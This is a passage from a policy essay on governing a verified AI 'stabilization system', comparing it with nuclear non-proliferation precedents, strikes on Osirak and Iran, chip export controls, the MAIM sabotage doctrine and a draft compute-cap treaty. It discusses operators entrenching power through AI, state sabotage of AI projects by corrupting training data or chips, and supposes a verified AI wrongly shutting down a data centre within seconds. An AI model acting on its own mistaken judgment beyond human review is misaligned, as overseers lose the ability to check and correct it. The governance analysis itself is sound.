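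The right of exit is probably the weakest of the safeguards, although in ordinary alliances the threat of leaving makes powerful members behave better. A stabilization system cannot let countries leave the limit on dangerous AI, because those that wanted to build it would leave first. It could let members stop paying, withdraw their data or cancel contracts for the operators' AI services. A group of states might also have the right to set up a second verified system under its own control if independent reviewers approved its specification and proof. Competition from that system would make it harder for the operators to exploit everyone else, though the two systems might come into conflict.

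All these safeguards are easier to remove once the operators are much stronger than everyone else. A government that can ignore an expiry date can probably ignore reviewers and keys too. The safeguards are therefore most valuable if they keep the operators from becoming that strong.

### Whether a race would be worse

Supporters of the plan can answer that an unmanaged race might be more likely to entrench its winner. A company or country that won with unconstrained AI would not be bound by an agreed specification, a time limit or shared keys, and its rivals would have no agreement to appeal to. If the only alternative is a race, a flawed system could be better even for India.

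The argument can hold even if the system is more likely than a race to entrench someone. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in Dalrymple's game, and the winner entrenches itself in 80% of the remaining cases. The chance of entrenchment is then 40%, and the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 10%. Now suppose the verified system has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its operators entrench themselves in 60% of the remaining cases. The chance of entrenchment is then about 60%, but the chance of avoiding both outcomes is about 40%, four times as high as in the race.

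These figures favour the system mainly because they assume the race is so dangerous. If the race had a 5% risk of catastrophe and its winner entrenched itself only half the time, it would have a better than 47% chance of avoiding both outcomes. A race might also produce several strong competitors that could restrain one another. There may be other options too, such as countries strengthening their defences or agreeing to halt dangerous development. The comparison can justify accepting an imperfect system, but not leaving out an expiry date when the founders would lose little by including one.

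Countries would have the best chance of agreeing on limits for whoever runs the system before they know who would benefit from leaving those limits out. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial agreements are possible only while the future is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Waiting until everyone understands AI better, as many people think wise for decisions with lasting consequences, could therefore rule out some agreements. The United States and China might both accept strict limits on whoever ends up running the system while each fears that it could be the other. Once one has a clear lead, it has much less reason to agree.

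Forethought adds that agreements between major powers to share resources could make the future more pluralistic and morally diverse. Its basic case for them is that every party gains by its own standards and nobody else is hurt. An agreement between the United States and China would meet that condition only if it also protected countries such as India and Kenya. Without that protection, the two powers could insure each other against losing while dividing the advantages the system gave them over everyone else.

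## Nuclear safeguards, preventive strikes and chip controls as precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union struck a bargain of this kind in the 1960s, when they negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, they kept their own bombs and most other countries promised never to build any. Governments have also tried to hold back dangerous technology without the consent of the countries targeted, by bombing reactors and withholding computer chips. No country has lived under a stabilization system, so these cases are the closest evidence of how countries would respond to one.

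| | Who agreed | Who inspected | What followed a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | Nearly every country | An international agency | Limits on trade, sometimes sanctions | Four countries outside the treaty have bombs |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States and its partners | An international owner, on paper | The plan collapsed | A Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Osirak strike, 1981 | Israel alone | The same agency, before the strike | Israel did not ask Iraq | A ruined reactor and a secret weapons programme |
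| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | The agency before, almost nobody since | Bombing | Ruined plants and missing uranium |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | More than 100 countries | Members' navies and customs officers | Many ships sail on | Some seizures, total effect unknown |
| US chip controls | The United States and some allies | Mainly US officials | No licence | Chinese laboratories behind, but still advancing |

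### Declaration, inspection and referral

The NPT came into force in 1970 with two classes of member. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. Every other member gives them up and accepts inspections (safeguards) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, these members can get help with nuclear power, and the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

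A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. Scher and colleagues, who used the system as a model for their AI agreement, cite a network of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency wants to notice quickly if a country diverts enough material for a bomb, which it puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

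If the inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-nation Board of Governors. The inspectors cannot punish the country, but the Board can refer it to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorize force. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto these measures, and the NPT allows the same five countries to keep nuclear weapons. All five must also approve any amendment to the treaty, and its members have never amended it.

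Nuclear safeguards are much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere in the same complex. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material, but countries can decline to sign it.

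Members can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving three months' notice and stating that extraordinary events have jeopardized their supreme interests. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites after finding signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. It left in 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more after the Security Council imposed sanctions.

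India refused to sign the treaty because it objected to the two classes, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed a group to restrict nuclear trade, and several governments imposed sanctions after India tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008, under American pressure, the exporters exempted India from their main restriction, which let it resume nuclear trade even though it had kept its weapons and had not joined the treaty.

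Pakistan and Israel also built bombs outside the NPT. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building them. But it gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb.

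### The Baruch Plan

An earlier American proposal would have put ownership, inspection and punishment under one institution, which is closer to what a stabilization system would do. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

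The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then negotiate controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs without a reliable way to check that Soviet scientists had stopped work. The Soviet government also expected America's friends to dominate the new authority. The two atomic bomb tests that the United States carried out in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations, did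 not help.

In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union, the one country close to building its own bomb, could block it in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect.

The founders of a stabilization system would face the same problem of timing. If the United States kept a working system in Nevada and asked China to dismantle its own projects, China would be in the Soviet Union's position of 1946. With locks that both countries had to open, they could give up control at the same time, which Baruch and Gromyko could not do. But they would have to install the locks before either country was far enough ahead to do without them.

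### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had never joined. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. It said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to accept safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. Israel neither provided redress nor accepted the safeguards.

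The attack achieved its immediate aim, but its longer-term effect is harder to judge. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that it forced Iraqi scientists to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

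A ten-year delay would have been a success if Iraq had been about to build a bomb anyway, but according to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on this research in The National Interest, Iraq's effort had been drifting and the reactor was poorly suited to weapons work. The IAEA later judged that its visual checks and accounting would have detected a diversion of material. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts that Saddam Hussein ordered a tenfold increase in scientists and money after the attack. The article applies political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" to a strike that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

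Israel also bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. A country with few scientists and one foreign-designed reactor may give up. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may instead intensify their efforts and move them underground, leaving the attacker with a false sense of security. Knowledge matters even more in AI. If the coalition destroyed an Indian data centre, the engineers would still know how to train the model and would have a stronger reason to hide the next attempt.

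### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how consent and force can follow each other in the same country. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enriching uranium and closer inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran then began to exceed the limits.

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by June 13, 2025, according to an IAEA report cited in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At the 60% enrichment Iran had reached, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's standard if Iran enriched it further.

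On June 12 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The Board could then have referred Iran to the Security Council, but Israel attacked the following day and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or explained what happened to the uranium. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

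Further fighting has not solved this. Another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June the US and Iran reached a preliminary deal. Its draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and offered to waive sanctions but not end them permanently (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). But in November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

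The agency is now worried about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

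Iran told the agency in November that the two could not discuss monitoring while Iran was under threat of attack, but said it was committed to resuming its safeguards obligations (AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). Iranian MPs have been debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)).

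Iran can enrich far less uranium than it could before the attacks. But in early June 2025 inspectors knew roughly how much uranium Iran had, and eighteen months later they did not. A coalition that shut down India's data centres could expect a similar result. It would stop the training runs it knew about, but India would have every reason to expel the people who could have told the coalition about any others.

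The Iran agreement did include a way to punish violations that no veto could block, as Baruch had wanted. Any participant that judged Iran to be in serious breach could trigger the return of UN sanctions after 30 days, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If a permanent member vetoed that resolution, the sanctions would return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, which made the sanctions harder to enforce.

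### Stopping shipments with partial consent

The Proliferation Security Initiative falls between a treaty and a strike. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. They had good grounds to board it because it flew no flag, but no law entitled them to keep the cargo, so the missiles went on to Yemen. In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the initiative so that countries could plan such searches together. More than 100 have since endorsed it, but it has no treaty, headquarters or inspectors of its own.

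Members promise to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flags. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many shipowners register their vessels. If Liberia does not answer a boarding request within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission. Liberia accepted that rule in advance, so its silence is much better evidence of consent than the silence of a country that never agreed to one.

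The initiative is still partly unilateral, because the buyer of the cargo has not agreed to lose it. China and India have not joined, and members generally have no right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas without permission from the country whose flag it flies. These gaps make the initiative less effective, but they also limit how much its members can abuse their power. A similar arrangement for AI chips could stop smugglers in many ports, but it would not stop a large country from making its own chips or buying them from a willing neighbour.

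### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 by requiring licences. In 2023 it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. China did not agree to this, and neither did most of the countries where Chinese companies have subsidiaries.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its rules for selling Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the earlier ambiguity to the withdrawal of another rule. According to Quartz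 (2026), one question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain restricted chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without owning or importing it. A new rule extended the controls to cover this kind of access. From November 19, exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

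If that is right, the rule would slow a rival without breaking into its computers, but it might not stop the rival. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and the controls give China another reason to develop its own chips.

Refusing to sell something is much easier to justify than destroying someone else's property, because buyers usually have no right to another country's products. The remote-access rule is harder to defend this way. It affects dealings between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, and neither government has a vote on it. Washington could also relax the rule next year or tighten it again, which gives them little to rely on. An agreed limit would at least require the parties to negotiate before changing it.

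### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do more than withhold chips. They argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI would alarm its rivals, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from starting one. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

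The sabotage would escalate. A state would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training data or cause its chips to fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could hide from these measures. Moving a data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

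"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes ways to keep threats of sabotage from leading to war. Rivals would tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary AI service by mistake. AI inspectors might eventually confirm that a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. The standoff is supposed to be temporary, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to give each side a reason to accept verification.

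MAIM requires no treaty, which makes it easier to start but leaves each government to judge the danger for itself. Any rival that considers a project too dangerous is likely to attack it. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the most fearful government decides for everyone.

The threats may also become less stable as technology improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defences could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and a dispute over a training run could quickly become a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of its rival's work and to sabotage it. Verified software would weaken both conditions, because rivals could not hack a data centre to spy on it or sabotage it.

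To China, an American project to build a stabilization system would look much like a bid for permanent dominance, even if its builders intended only to prevent a catastrophe. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China would try to sabotage the system before it was finished. The founders would therefore need China's agreement before they started building, both for their own safety and for legitimacy.

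### A draft treaty and its outsiders

Researchers have tried to write such an agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is more detailed and unusually explicit about what would happen to countries that refused.

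The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Only members could own the hardware or carry out the supervised work. Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

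Under the draft, if India refused to join and trained a model above the limit, members would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Any member with credible evidence could then take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking and seizing chips to military strikes. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to announce its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or change India's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these requirements.

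These limits are much better than none, but the body that applies them is not independent. An Executive Council would review each attack, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding that it had broken the rules. Surprise inspections would also need consensus, so China, for example, could block an inspection of its own sites.

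Joining would give India some protection but little power. The Council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, who could only make recommendations. India would therefore be accepting both today's limits and whatever the United States and China later agreed to.

The agreement would also be hard to leave. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or destroy its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He also warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A government that would have to give up its chips to leave openly may prefer to stay and cheat.

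Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for being so strict. They regard a single superintelligence anywhere as comparable to a large nuclear war, so they cannot allow withdrawal the way the NPT does. They state the threat of force openly because they think this would deter violations and because a written rule can also restrict how members use force. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent but stress that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work. The loss of access to Iran's uranium since then illustrates the difference.

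### Uranium, chips and software

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Advanced chips are like enriched uranium in that they are expensive, few companies can make them, and a large project needs a lot of them. Inspectors can count them, and exporters can refuse to supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposals for tracking chips on methods governments developed for nuclear material.

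Material accounting works badly for software. The theft of 25 kilograms of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a model's weights can be copied without anything going missing. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer be monitored.

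This is why their draft restricts research as well as hardware. The IAEA counts nuclear material and inspects buildings, but an AI agency might also have to interview researchers and track where they worked. That would intrude much further into ordinary life, and it would be harder to show that a country had complied.

Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in how much failure the world can tolerate. Four countries have acquired bombs outside the NPT without destroying the world, and most people still regard the treaty as a success. If one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, a similar record for AI controls would be a disaster. Supporters of a stabilization system can therefore reasonably argue for something stronger than the NPT. But needing perfect enforcement does not mean that force would provide it, and the hidden programmes in Iraq and the missing uranium in Iran suggest that it might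 not.

The biggest difference is that a single stabilization system could both inspect and enforce. Under the NPT, inspectors take measurements, the IAEA's Board judges compliance, the Security Council decides on punishment and governments carry it out. This is slow, and a veto can stop it, but each stage gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no such programme.

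The inspectors could not prevent that war, but they left an independent record that its main justification was doubtful. If a verified AI wrongly concluded that an Indian data centre was training a dangerous model, it could shut the centre down within seconds, and the only evidence might come from the AI that made the mistake. Founders could preserve some of the older separation by having one institution run the detectors and another authorize shutdowns, with a short emergency power for urgent cases.

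### Consent and durability

The NPT has lasted for more than fifty years with nearly every country as a member, while attacks on nuclear sites have often needed repeating. This is weak evidence that agreed limits last longer than limits imposed by force. Countries that join a treaty may be the ones that wanted bombs least, in which case their restraint would have lasted without it. Some also joined under pressure. For example, the United States pushed South Korea to ratify the treaty in 1975 by threatening to withdraw support.

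The parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran consented to it, but the United States left less than three years later, mainly because a new president thought his country would do better without it. To last, even a freely negotiated limit must remain worthwhile for the parties strong enough to abandon it.

There are also very few cases to learn from. The world has had one major non-proliferation treaty, and Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare. Iraq accelerated its efforts after an attack, Syria did not, and it is too early to know what Iran will do. Nobody could use these cases to estimate how often a forcible shutdown would succeed, and AI differs enough from nuclear weapons that even a larger sample might mislead.

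The evidence about information is more convincing, because it does not depend on guessing what would have happened otherwise. Inspectors need access to buildings, records and people, and a country can withdraw that access when it feels threatened. Attackers can destroy what they have already found, but they usually make the rest harder to find. A stabilization system might reduce this problem with better surveillance, though a country could respond by hiding its computers more carefully.

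Other governments also notice who gets attacked. Iraq and Iran were both members of the NPT and had admitted inspectors before the strikes. North Korea expelled its inspectors, built a bomb and has faced sanctions, but nobody has bombed its nuclear plants. A government deciding whether to declare its data centres to a new AI authority could conclude that declaring them would only give attackers a list of targets. To persuade it otherwise, the authority's strongest members would have to promise not to attack a declared site while inspectors had access to it, and keep that promise even when they disliked what the inspectors found.
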